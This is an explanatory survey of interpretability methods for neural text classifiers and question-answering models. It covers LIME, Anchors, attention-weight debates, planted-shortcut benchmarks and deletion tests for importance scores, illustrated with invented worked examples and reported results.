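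The method tracks the network's output, so it would detect a change if "but" cleared the network's memory, which cell decomposition can miss. However, it stops when the probability first crosses the threshold, so it misses later changes. In a sentence about a person's birthplace, for example, the probability reached 0.59 at "in" and then fell to 0.52.

Many of the resulting patterns look sensible, such as "leading causes of" for cause and effect and "was inside a" for contents and container. Others are very general, such as "of the" for a part and its whole and "by the" for a product and its producer. "By the" also occurs in "damage caused by the bombing", which is a case of cause and effect. Gupta and Schütze judged the patterns by inspection and extracted them only from sentences that the network labelled correctly. They did not test whether a pattern produces the same answer in new sentences,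 and they left the effect of corrupting the patterns to future work.

### Choosing a few explanations to read

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can explain a single prediction by any classifier. LIME deletes random words from the text, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

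Their method for describing a whole model, SP-LIME, selects a small set of texts for a person to read. Let $W_{ij}$ be the score of word $j$ in text $i$. The importance of a word, and the coverage of a set of texts $V$, are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ scored in some text of } V} I_j$$

The algorithm repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage the most, until it has as many texts as the person is willing to read. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

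Suppose LIME gives the following words a score of 1 in four invented reviews, and all other words a score of 0:

| Review | Scored words | Coverage alone | Coverage added after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not, worth, service | 4.24 | – |
| B | not, worth | 2.83 | 0 |
| C | cold, service | 2.41 | 1 |
| D | soggy, fries | 2.00 | 2 |

If the reader has time for two reviews, SP-LIME selects A and D. It skips B, which has the second-highest coverage on its own, because A already covers everything B does. SP-LIME produces texts with highlighted words, so the reader still has to notice any pattern. LIME also scores "not" and "worth" separately, and its linear model has no term for their combination.

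Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with simulated users on book and DVD reviews. They added ten artificial words that were linked to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Then they trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least 5% apart on the test data. The simulated user saw a few explanations, distrusted any artificial word in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than the other methods. A real person would have a harder task because they wouldn't know in advance which words to distrust.

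SP-LIME also takes a lot of compute. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), it has to explain every text before it can choose among them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies per explanation, so explaining all the Yelp training reviews would take 8.4 billion runs of the model.

### How the pooling formula changes the ranking

Other methods pool the word scores into a ranked list. Mor and colleagues compared several formulas for this, using scores that mark each occurrence of a word as important or unimportant. For a given class, let $A^+_w$ be the number of times word $w$ is important in texts that the model assigns to that class, and $A^-_w$ the number of times it is unimportant. Ranking by $A^+_w$ gives the same order as SP-LIME's square-root formula. In 2019, Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas proposed the average, $A^+_w / (A^+_w + A^-_w)$.

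Mor and colleagues' own formula assumes that important and unimportant words come from two different distributions, and that a word marked as important really is important with probability $\alpha$. They estimate how likely a word is under the distribution of important words:

$$q_w = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+_w}{\sum_v A^+_v} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\frac{A^-_w}{\sum_v A^-_v}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they used, this is twice the word's share of the important marks, minus its share of the unimportant ones. A final smoothing step turns negative values into probabilities without changing the words' ranking. The next table applies the three formulas to an invented collection with four words, with each word's rank in brackets.

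| Word | Important | Unimportant | Sum | Average | Frequency-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 150 | 9,800 | 150 (1) | 0.02 (4) | −0.13 (4) |
| small | 120 | 180 | 120 (2) | 0.40 (3) | 0.67 (1) |
| waste | 80 | 20 | 80 (3) | 0.80 (2) | 0.45 (2) |
| samosa | 1 | 0 | 1 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 0.01 (3) |

The frequency-weighted formula moves both "the" and "samosa" down the list. It also puts "small" above "waste", although "waste" is twice as likely to be important when it occurs. That order suits explaining the model's decisions overall, because "small" accounts for more of them, but "waste" is a better sign of what the model will do with a particular review.

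Mor and colleagues tested the formulas on classifiers for tweets and for spam in Amazon reviews, including one based on the transformer DeBERTa. For genuine toy reviews, the average ranked words like "narrower" and "mouths" highest, while the square root of the sum gave high ranks to "it" and "the". The frequency-weighted list included "broke", "small" and "waste", but also "not", "it" and "would".

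They then deleted the top 20 words from the texts and measured how much the probability of the class fell. The average did worst, and the other formulas performed about equally well, so they preferred the frequency-weighted list largely because its words looked more informative.

A further test gives stronger evidence that the words affect the model's predictions. When the researchers added the sentence "It is just a small item" to toy reviews of the opposite class, accuracy dropped by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". In another sentence, "disappointed" caused a 32% drop and "unsatisfied" a 2% drop. The classifier responded much more to the particular words than to the meaning they share with their replacements. The researchers wrote these sentences by hand, so the results don't show how common such large effects are.

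The word scores came from Anchors, a method that needs many runs of the model. Its released code took almost two days to process 10,000 documents, and an improved version took more than an hour. Mor and colleagues made it up to 30 times faster by skipping words that could no longer reach the top of the list and by accepting less certain scores for each occurrence. The faster versions generally shared about 80% of their top words with the full calculation. The study covered only single words, and including phrases would greatly increase the number of candidates.

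### Rules with a precision guarantee

The researchers behind LIME developed Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a set of words that is enough to keep the model's prediction the same when most of the other words may change. If $f(d)$ is the model's prediction for text $d$, and $x$ is a randomly altered copy of $d$, the anchor must satisfy

$$\Pr\big[f(x) = f(d) \mid x \text{ contains the anchor}\big] \ge \tau$$

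This probability is the anchor's precision, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95. For text, a language model creates the altered copies by filling in blanks. The search begins with an empty rule, tries candidate words on the copies, adds the most precise one, and repeats. Suppose the language model keeps "not" and "worth" in a review and rewrites the rest. If the prediction stays negative in 97% of the copies, the two words are an anchor. Because the method estimates precision from a sample, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, 90% by default.

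The guarantee covers only these altered copies, not reviews in general. If a review is so full of complaints that nearly every copy stays negative, even "the" meets the threshold. This may be how Sushil and colleagues got a rule that labelled Treebank sentences containing "the" as negative.

To describe a whole model, Anchors selects a fixed number of its most precise rules, each of which must cover at least one text that the others do not. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, found that if this number is too small, some classes may get no rule at all. Their own method, CFIRE, works with any attribution method and builds rules as follows:

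1. Use an attribution method to find the important features of each example.
2. Find groups of features that are often important together.
3. For each group, find ranges of feature values that contain examples of only one predicted class.
4. Select a small set of these ranges that covers the examples.

Step 2 keeps only closed groups. Suppose "worth" and "money" are important together in half of the reviews, and "not" is also important in all of those reviews. The method keeps "not", "worth" and "money" as one group and drops the smaller group of "worth" and "money", which adds no information. In an example with six sets of features, Müller and colleagues reduce 19 frequent groups to 7 closed ones.

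They tested CFIRE on 700 models, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They report precise, compact rules for nearly all the models, and found that being able to choose the attribution method improved the results considerably. Their scores also measure fidelity rather than accuracy. But all 14 datasets are tables, where a rule might require an age between 30 and 45. Text has no such fixed columns. Turning it into a table of word counts would discard the word order that separates "not worth the money" from "worth the money, not bad".

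### Rules inside a transformer

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for patterns inside GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They then searched for rules that predict when each resulting feature is active. For example, one feature follows a skip-gram rule and is active at "then" if "If" came anywhere earlier.

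The rules come from the model's weights. Let $q$ be a feature of the current token, $k$ a feature of an earlier token, and $u$ the direction of the output feature. If $d_q$ and $d_k$ are the directions that represent $q$ and $k$ inside the model, then

$$\text{attention score} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k, \qquad \text{value score} = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned weights. The attention score determines how strongly the head looks at the earlier token, and the value score determines whether the earlier token raises or lowers the output feature. A pair with two high scores gives a skip-gram rule. If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the pair gives an absence rule, meaning that the earlier token suppresses the feature.

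An invented example shows how suppression works. Suppose "If" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, and ten other tokens have scores of 0 for both. The head converts attention scores to shares with a softmax, so "If" gets a share of $e^2/(e^2 + 10)$, or 0.42, and the output is 0.42. Now add a distractor with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5. It takes 54% of the attention, which cuts the share for "If" to 20%, and its negative value score lowers the output further, to 0.20 − 0.27 = −0.07. Activations cannot be negative, so the feature switches off.

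In GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a feature that was active at "com" in web addresses, but less so if "twitter" appeared in the text. Someone who looked only at the texts that activated it most would probably miss this, because those texts wouldn't contain "twitter". When the researchers added distractors to the start of texts, the activation fell further with each copy. Another feature became more active the more often the word "games" appeared, which a rule based only on a word's presence cannot describe.

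The paper tested the skip-gram rules on 100 sampled features per head, checking whether the rules could separate the texts that activated a feature most from texts that didn't activate it at all. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the results were worse in later layers. The test left out texts with weak activation, which makes it easier than predicting the feature in ordinary text. The paper's estimates of how many features have a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority, so it is unclear how common absence rules are.

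These rules are more flexible than Murdoch and Szlam's strings, but each describes a much smaller part of a model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and writing 100 rules for each of just the sampled features would produce 1.44 million rules. Each rule predicts an internal feature, not the model's next word or its answer to a question. To find out why a transformer labels a review negative, a researcher would have to follow many such features through the later layers, including the feed-forward layers that the method leaves out.

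### Pooling by context

Murdoch and Szlam sorted their film patterns by question type. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to customer-service conversations in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*. They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small transformer, to detect when a chatbot is posing as a customer.

EMMM first divides each message by dialogue act, meaning what the customer is doing, such as stating a preferred hotel area. It then scores the words, averages the word scores within each phrase, and pools the phrases separately for each act. For a new message, it combines the top phrases for the acts in that message. Phrases such as "any options?" pointed to a chatbot when the speaker was stating travel needs, while "my wife" pointed to a human.

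Yuan and colleagues used Mor and colleagues' deletion test to compare these lists with lists pooled over all conversations. In every setting they tried, deleting the top phrases for the relevant acts lowered the model's probability more than deleting the top phrases from the lists for all conversations. This may be partly because phrases from similar messages are more likely to occur in the new message, and deleting a phrase that isn't there has no effect. Even so, the result supports pooling within a context when the aim is to explain a particular text.

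In a survey, 13 people compared EMMM's reports with plain lists of scores and preferred the reports in 69% of 52 responses. The reports included explanations in ordinary sentences as well as patterns, so the survey does not show how much the patterns helped. As with Yelp reviews, a simple model was enough for the task. A small neural network using weighted word counts averaged 0.994, compared with 0.986 for EMMM.

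### When stop words top the list

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) pooled word scores for LayoutLMv3, a transformer that processes a scanned document's text, layout and image together. They took the highest-scoring 1% of words in each document and counted how often each word appeared. Stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") dominated the lists for all five datasets shown, including DocVQA, where the model answers questions about documents.

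Saifullah and colleagues think this may largely reflect how common stop words are. Their count favours frequent words, like the sum in the earlier example, which ranked "the" first although it was important in only 2% of its occurrences. Dividing by each word's total frequency, or using the frequency-weighted formula, would help show whether the model relies on stop words. The scoring method could also contribute. For occlusion, which the study rates as the most reliable method overall, the researchers hid eight tokens at a time, so a stop word can share the score of an important neighbour.

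The lists were still useful in some cases. "Dear" and "Mr." appeared often for letters, as expected. But "tobacco" and "cigarette" were prominent in several unrelated document types, probably because the documents came from the tobacco industry. Saifullah and colleagues suspect the model may be relying on this quirk of the dataset.

Their attribution methods also gave different results for how much the text mattered. On the same collection of scanned documents, raw attention scores placed up to 80% of the most important features in the image, while integrated gradients placed most of them in the text. A list of top words can look convincing even if the model relied mainly on the page's appearance.

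### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs from the model | What it returns | Where researchers tested it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-to-pattern | Output probabilities | One n-gram per sentence | Recurrent network, relation classification | Inspection |
| SP-LIME | Outputs | A few texts with scored words | Random forests, book and DVD reviews | Simulated users |
| Frequency-weighted pooling | Outputs | Ranked words | DeBERTa and others, tweets and Amazon reviews | Deleting and adding words |
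| Anchors | Outputs | Words that keep a prediction the same | LSTM, film-review sentences | Agreement with the model |
| CFIRE | Outputs and any attribution scores | Ranges of feature values | 700 models, tabular data | Agreement with the model |
| Attention rules | Weights and internal features | Skip-grams, absences and counts | GPT-2 small, web text | Predicting internal features |
| Pooling by dialogue act | Any attribution scores | Phrases for each act | DistilGPT2, customer conversations | Deleting words |
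| Counting top words | Any attribution scores | Words for each class | LayoutLMv3, scanned documents | Inspection |

The transformers in these tests are small by current standards, and most are classifiers trained for one task. Methods that need only a model's outputs could in principle work on a large commercial model, but the cost of thousands of runs per text is a serious obstacle. Attention rules avoid that cost but require access to the model's weights, so outside researchers could apply them only to open-weight models.

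For a large language model that answers in free text, researchers would also have to decide which outputs count as the same answer before pooling anything. They could then measure the fidelity of a list of patterns much as they would for an LSTM.

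## Do importance scores show what the network uses?

A list of high-scoring phrases such as "not worth the money" and "worst customer service ever" looks right because we already know what angry reviews say. Any method that favours emotional words would produce a similar list, even if the network relied on something else. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) compared a transformer's attention scores with an emotion lexicon and found the highest scores on strongly positive and negative words, but a lexicon can't show which words the network used.

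A correct importance score can also look wrong to a human annotator. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes a surname, "Kolstad", that appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. A network trained on these posts has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. One scoring method marked the name as relevant in a post, but the post's human annotator did not, so judging the method by the annotator's choices would count against it.

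Comparing several methods doesn't settle the matter either, because they often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) scored the words of one film-review sentence for one BERT network. Gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. To find out which methods to trust, researchers need cases where they already know which words the network uses.

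### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues created such cases by inserting invented tokens into three datasets, including the Treebank. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One invented token makes the label negative and another makes it positive.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

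They sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, labeled the texts according to the rule, and added them to the training data, which grew by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token would not be enough to predict the label.

Next they checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by testing them on texts that all contained one. Networks trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. The ordinary words therefore didn't help predict these labels, so the networks trained on the mixed data must have relied on the planted tokens.

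A good method should rank those tokens first. For Treebank sentences, the table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two for the other shortcuts.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
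| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Scoring tokens by the length of the gradient finds the shortcut almost perfectly on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information directly past each layer. Whatever the reason, a method's results on one kind of network are a poor guide to its results on another.

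Success with single words doesn't carry over to combinations either. On an LSTM trained on longer film reviews, gradient times input found the single token every time, but its precision for the token in context was 0.35. Small choices in how the score is computed also affect the results. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced the LSTM's single-token precision on the Treebank from 0.95 to 0.28. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another group, working with BERT, found planted words in the Treebank only 12–13% of the time.

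Murdoch and Szlam used LSTMs to compare cell decomposition with gradient lengths, which these results show to be a poor choice for anything longer than a word. Neither cell decomposition nor contextual decomposition was among the methods tested, so we can't place them in the table. Each figure comes from a single trained network. A planted token is an extreme case because it always predicts the label, whereas "not worth the money" may shift the probability only a little in a review with dozens of other complaints. A method that misses planted tokens will probably miss subtler patterns, but a method that finds planted tokens might still miss the subtler patterns.

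### Texts joined from different classes

Poerner and colleagues avoided artificial tokens by splitting test documents into sentences, shuffling them, and joining ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network labels a hybrid "positive", the word with the highest score for "positive" should come from a positive review. This doesn't always hold, because a positive review can contain a complaint, but the researchers argue that such exceptions don't invalidate comparisons between methods.

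They also trained networks to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Here the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject, which may be many words back. The table gives success rates for the LSTMs and a comparison with words that people marked as relevant in about 140 newsgroup posts.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Words marked by people | Subject of the verb |
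|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 6% | 27% |
| Gradient length | 67% | 25% | 7% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 81% | 59% | 14% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 60% | 21% | 78% |
| One word blanked out | 74% | 60% | 19% | 86% |
| Cell decomposition | 92% | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 91% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LIME variant using short extracts | 93% | 83% | 76% | 67% |

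Picking a word at random succeeds 70% of the time on Yelp, presumably because the class with more sentences usually decides the label. Gradient length does slightly worse than random choice. Cell decomposition is among the best methods in every column, which is the strongest independent evidence in its favour. The LIME variant does well except on verbs, where its extracts of at most six words often leave out the subject.

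Poerner and colleagues nevertheless advise against cell decomposition. It measures only what a word adds to the memory, not the word's effects through the gates, and it was less consistent on other recurrent designs. On two designs that process words in windows of five, it found the right sentence in 79% and 80% of the newsgroup hybrids but a word marked by people in only 36% and 51% of posts. They think it credits the wrong word within the window. The hybrid test doesn't detect this error because any word in the right sentence counts. A phrase search needs the right words, since a score that is off by a word or two can turn "not worth the money" into "the money was".

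### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arras and colleagues used arithmetic instead of language. They trained LSTMs with a single memory coordinate to read a sequence of numbers, two of them in a special slot, and output either the sum of those two or the first minus the second. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, a network that subtracts should output 0.3, and we would expect scores of 0.9 and −0.6, with 0 for everything else. Across many sequences, the first number's score should have a correlation of 1 with the first number, and the second number's score should have a correlation of −1 with the second.

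On addition, gradient times input, leave-one-out, contextual decomposition and the authors' own version of relevance propagation all had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers. Subtraction separated them:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
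| Relevance propagation | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |

Addition gives the same result in any order, but to subtract, the network has to store whether a number has already arrived. This requires its gates and resembles negation, where "not" changes how a network processes the words after it. Contextual decomposition's failure is therefore surprising, because the method separated positive from negative uses of negation in LSTMs trained on reviews. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates were close to fully open or fully closed, where the method splits them inaccurately. An LSTM with a single memory coordinate may have gates at these extremes more often than a larger one would.

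Changing the size of the network can change the outcome. The follow-up *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that relevance propagation did worse on the arithmetic tasks in LSTMs with more memory cells, and warns that a method that passes the subtraction test may still be unsuitable for a complex task. The arithmetic results are better treated as a reason to check contextual decomposition on each new network than as a final judgment of its phrase scores. Arras and colleagues did not include cell decomposition, so the results provide no direct evidence about it.

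### Deleting words

With real text, there is no known correct answer to check the scores against. The most common test is to delete the words with the highest scores and see how much the network's output changes. If a method has found the words the network uses, deleting them should change the output more than deleting words at random.

Arras and colleagues tried this on 1,849 Treebank sentences, removing up to three words from each. In sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, they removed the words with the highest scores for the true class and measured the fall in accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they removed the words with the lowest scores for the true class and measured the rise. They scaled the results to 0 for random deletion and 100 for deletion guided by leave-one-out (using changes in probability).

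| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, squared | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |

Contextual decomposition is good at finding words that support a class but much worse at finding words that count against it. The squared gradient is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly matter. Removing those words corrects fewer mistakes than removing words at random.

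The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data. If "the food was not worth the money" becomes "the food was the", the output may change because the grammar is broken. The subtraction task shows that this can happen. Leave-one-out did badly there, probably because the network had always seen two numbers in training and gave odd outputs when one was missing. Yet the deletion test uses leave-one-out as its standard, with a score of 100, so a method can score well there by matching an unreliable measurement.

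One solution is to train a new network on the altered texts, so that it has seen gaps during training. Bastings and colleagues cite a study that did this with LSTMs and found that the quality of the scores depended on the task. But the new network may learn to use different words. Suppose every bad review contains both "rude" and "overpriced", and the original network relied only on "rude". After we delete "rude" everywhere, a new network can learn to use "overpriced" and be just as accurate, which would wrongly suggest that "rude" had not mattered to the original network.

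Another option is to fill the gap with something the network was trained on. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, LIME found 88% of the context tokens when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, and 62% when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues point out that the networks' training on the task had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Deleting the words gave worse results on average than either replacement. In the phrase experiments described earlier, Jin and colleagues went further and had a language model generate new words around each phrase, although they still blanked out the phrase itself.

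*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes solving the problem during training. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a given set of changes to the input and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way. Deletion tests would then be fair only for models trained on inputs with deletions, so we could not use this definition to examine an existing LSTM without retraining it.

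Despite this objection, deletion remains a standard test for large language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) evaluated its method by altering the inputs of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. The results are consistent, but both measures are open to the same objection.

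Large models add another difficulty because they can answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares what a model writes from only the highlighted sentences with what it writes from all the others. If the highlighted sentences matter, the first text should match the original output and the second should not. In practice the second often remains plausible, because the model fills in the missing information with what it learned in training. So if removing a sentence changes the output only slightly, that doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence when it was there. The WikiMovies LSTM couldn't fill gaps from memory so easily, since it had to choose an entity from the article it was given.

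### The dispute over attention weights

Many LSTMs of the late 2010s had an attention layer that seemed to make importance scores unnecessary. Instead of using only the last hidden state, the network gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ and uses the weighted average:

$$h_\alpha = \alpha_1 h_1 + \alpha_2 h_2 + \dots + \alpha_T h_T, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_T = 1$$

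Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, for example whether a weight of 0.6 on "waste" means that "waste" was the main reason for the label. They studied LSTMs for sentiment, question answering and several other tasks.

The first test compared the attention weights with other importance scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the Treebank, the correlation was about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out. On questions about CNN news articles, it was 0.20 and 0.16. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better. Attention agreed better with gradients (0.69 on the Treebank) in a simpler network where each hidden state depended on only one word.

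Then they changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. For one negative film review, they found weights that moved the focus from "waste" to "was" and left the probability of "positive" at 0.01. They concluded that a heatmap of attention weights does not show why the network gave its answer.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. In a two-class network, the class score is the attention-weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would give alone. If a bidirectional LSTM has already carried the review's negative sentiment into every hidden state, each might score between −2.1 and −1.8. Any attention weights would then give a probability of "positive" between 0.11 and 0.14. The weight on "was" applies to a hidden state that may contain the effect of "waste", so it shows how much that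 position counted but not which word supplied the information.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a network learns to compute its attention weights along with everything else, so finding other weights separately for each review does not show that a network exists that would produce them. They also argued that one explanation is not wrong just because another exists.

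When they forced all the attention weights to be equal, the F-score on the Treebank fell only from 0.831 to 0.822, so attention was hardly needed there and we could not have learned much from shuffling the weights. They then trained a single network per dataset to produce unusual weights on every text while giving the same outputs as the original. These networks succeeded, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

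Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On a set of longer film reviews, its F-score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights and 0.700 with the unusual ones. An exception was the medical notes about anaemia, where the unusual weights did just as well as the original ones. The original weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they show how the LSTM reached its answer.

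In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, asking only whether the attention weights identify the hidden states that matter. They set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, which kept the weighted average within the range the network had seen in training. The classification stayed the same in at least 84% of documents from four datasets. They also removed items one at a time until the classification changed. For 10 of 16 networks, ordering the removals by gradient required fewer of them than ordering by attention weight in more than half of the documents.

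Question answering may be different. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only classification, but they note that shuffling the weights had a much larger effect on the CNN questions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied their method of training unusual weights to question answering, but the method failed to produce different weights. This may be because the network needs attention to locate the answer, whereas the verdict on a review can be present throughout the text.

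For finding word patterns, the correlations matter more than the debate about what counts as an explanation. If the hidden state at "money" carries the effect of "not worth the", a list built from attention weights might include "money" but miss the phrase.

### When does pooling help?

So far the tests have concerned scores in single texts, but Murdoch and Szlam's patterns come from averages over many. Averaging removes some kinds of error and leaves others untouched. Suppose each score for a phrase is off by a fixed amount $b$ plus a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $N$ independent occurrences, the typical error of the average is

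$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the typical error is 1.04 for one occurrence, 0.32 for a hundred and 0.30 for ten thousand. Beyond the first hundred, more reviews make us more certain of the estimate, but it remains off by about 0.3.

Several of the errors described so far are fixed in this sense. If an LSTM uses "but" only to clear its memory, cell decomposition gives "but" no credit in any review. Taking the length of a gradient also turns random error into fixed error before the pooling begins. If a word's true gradient is 0 and the noise is equally often +1 and −1, the signed values average 0, but every length is 1, so the lengths average 1.

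Errors can also vary from review to review without averaging out. Cell decomposition's scores for long phrases tended to pick up the sentiment of the surrounding text. Suppose the neutral phrase "asked our waiter" gets an extra 0.5 towards "negative" in every negative review and 0.5 towards "positive" in every positive one. These errors average to 0 if the phrase occurs equally often in both, but if 80% of its occurrences are in negative reviews, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 towards "negative", however many reviews we pool.

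Comparing several methods won't necessarily expose such errors, because the methods may share them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used attribution methods to score internal features of GPT-2 small on Treebank sentences, then intervened on those features directly and measured the effects. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. The study tested features inside a small transformer, not words in an LSTM, but the same caution applies to any list supported mainly by agreement between two methods.

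They also compared scores for individual examples with scores averaged over the dataset. The individual scores were better at predicting the direction of an effect. Their apparent advantage in ranking importance came from reflecting how active each feature was in the example. Xie and Al-Moubayed recommend testing direction and importance separately. Murdoch and Szlam's list depends on both, since it labels phrases by direction and ranks them by importance.

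To measure the systematic errors in a pooled list, we could insert a meaningless phrase mostly into negative reviews and confirm that adding or removing it doesn't change the trained network's output. The phrase's place on the list would then show how much the sentiment of the surrounding text had affected its score.

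## What do question-answering models rely on?

Cell decomposition did well in most tests of importance scores, so the film patterns Murdoch and Szlam found with it are a reasonable place to start. Some express the relation the question asks about, while others have more to do with particular names or how Wikipedia articles begin.

### Reading the film patterns

In an article about a film, the name after "written by" is the writer's, so a network that picks it when asked for the writer is right for a good reason. The pattern should work equally well in a newspaper or a press release. "Film adapted from ENT" is slightly less direct because it identifies the author of the original work, whom the database sometimes lists as a writer of the film. For example, it lists Philip K. Dick as a writer of *Blade Runner*.

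"Starring Ben Affleck" also expresses the right relation, but only for one actor. The network may have learned from its training questions that Affleck is often a correct answer. If so, his name would add to the score even without "starring". The same may be true of Dickens in "film adaptation of Charles Dickens'", which is on the list for writers. One could test this by replacing Affleck's name with an unfamiliar one and measuring how far the probability falls, but Murdoch and Szlam report no such test.

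The phrase "is a 2014 french" follows a formula for describing films, in which "is a" is followed by the year, often a nationality, the genre, and then the director and stars. In Murdoch and Szlam's examples, *Another 48 Hrs.* "is a 1990", *Trespass* "is a 1992 action" and *Fate* "is a 2001 turkish". A network that has learned this order can answer questions about the year, genre or language by taking the word in the right position. This method would be much less useful for film reviews, which rarely open this way.

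One example suggests that a word of the right type may be enough for a model to choose it as the answer. The question asks how popular *Les Misérables* was, and the word scores lead up to "famous" in an opening that describes the film as "based upon the famous". In that phrase, "famous" describes the work the film is based on rather than the film itself.

The LSTM also needs very little of the question. The system has usually already used the film's title to fetch the article, so the LSTM needs the question only to identify which relation to look for. In "Which person wrote the movie last of the dogmen?", the word "wrote" is enough. Experiments on other systems suggest that this reliance on a small part of the question is common.

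### Which question words matter

The paper that introduced integrated gradients includes a small study of a network that reads a question about a table and predicts whether the answer will be a number, a date, a yes or no, or some other text. The study scored the words in each question by their contribution to the prediction. Most of the high-scoring words matched rules people already used, such as "how many" for a number. "Total number" wasn't in those rules but was a sensible addition. However, "charles" pushed the network towards yes or no, as in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish. Presumably a few yes-or-no questions in the training data happened to mention a Charles.

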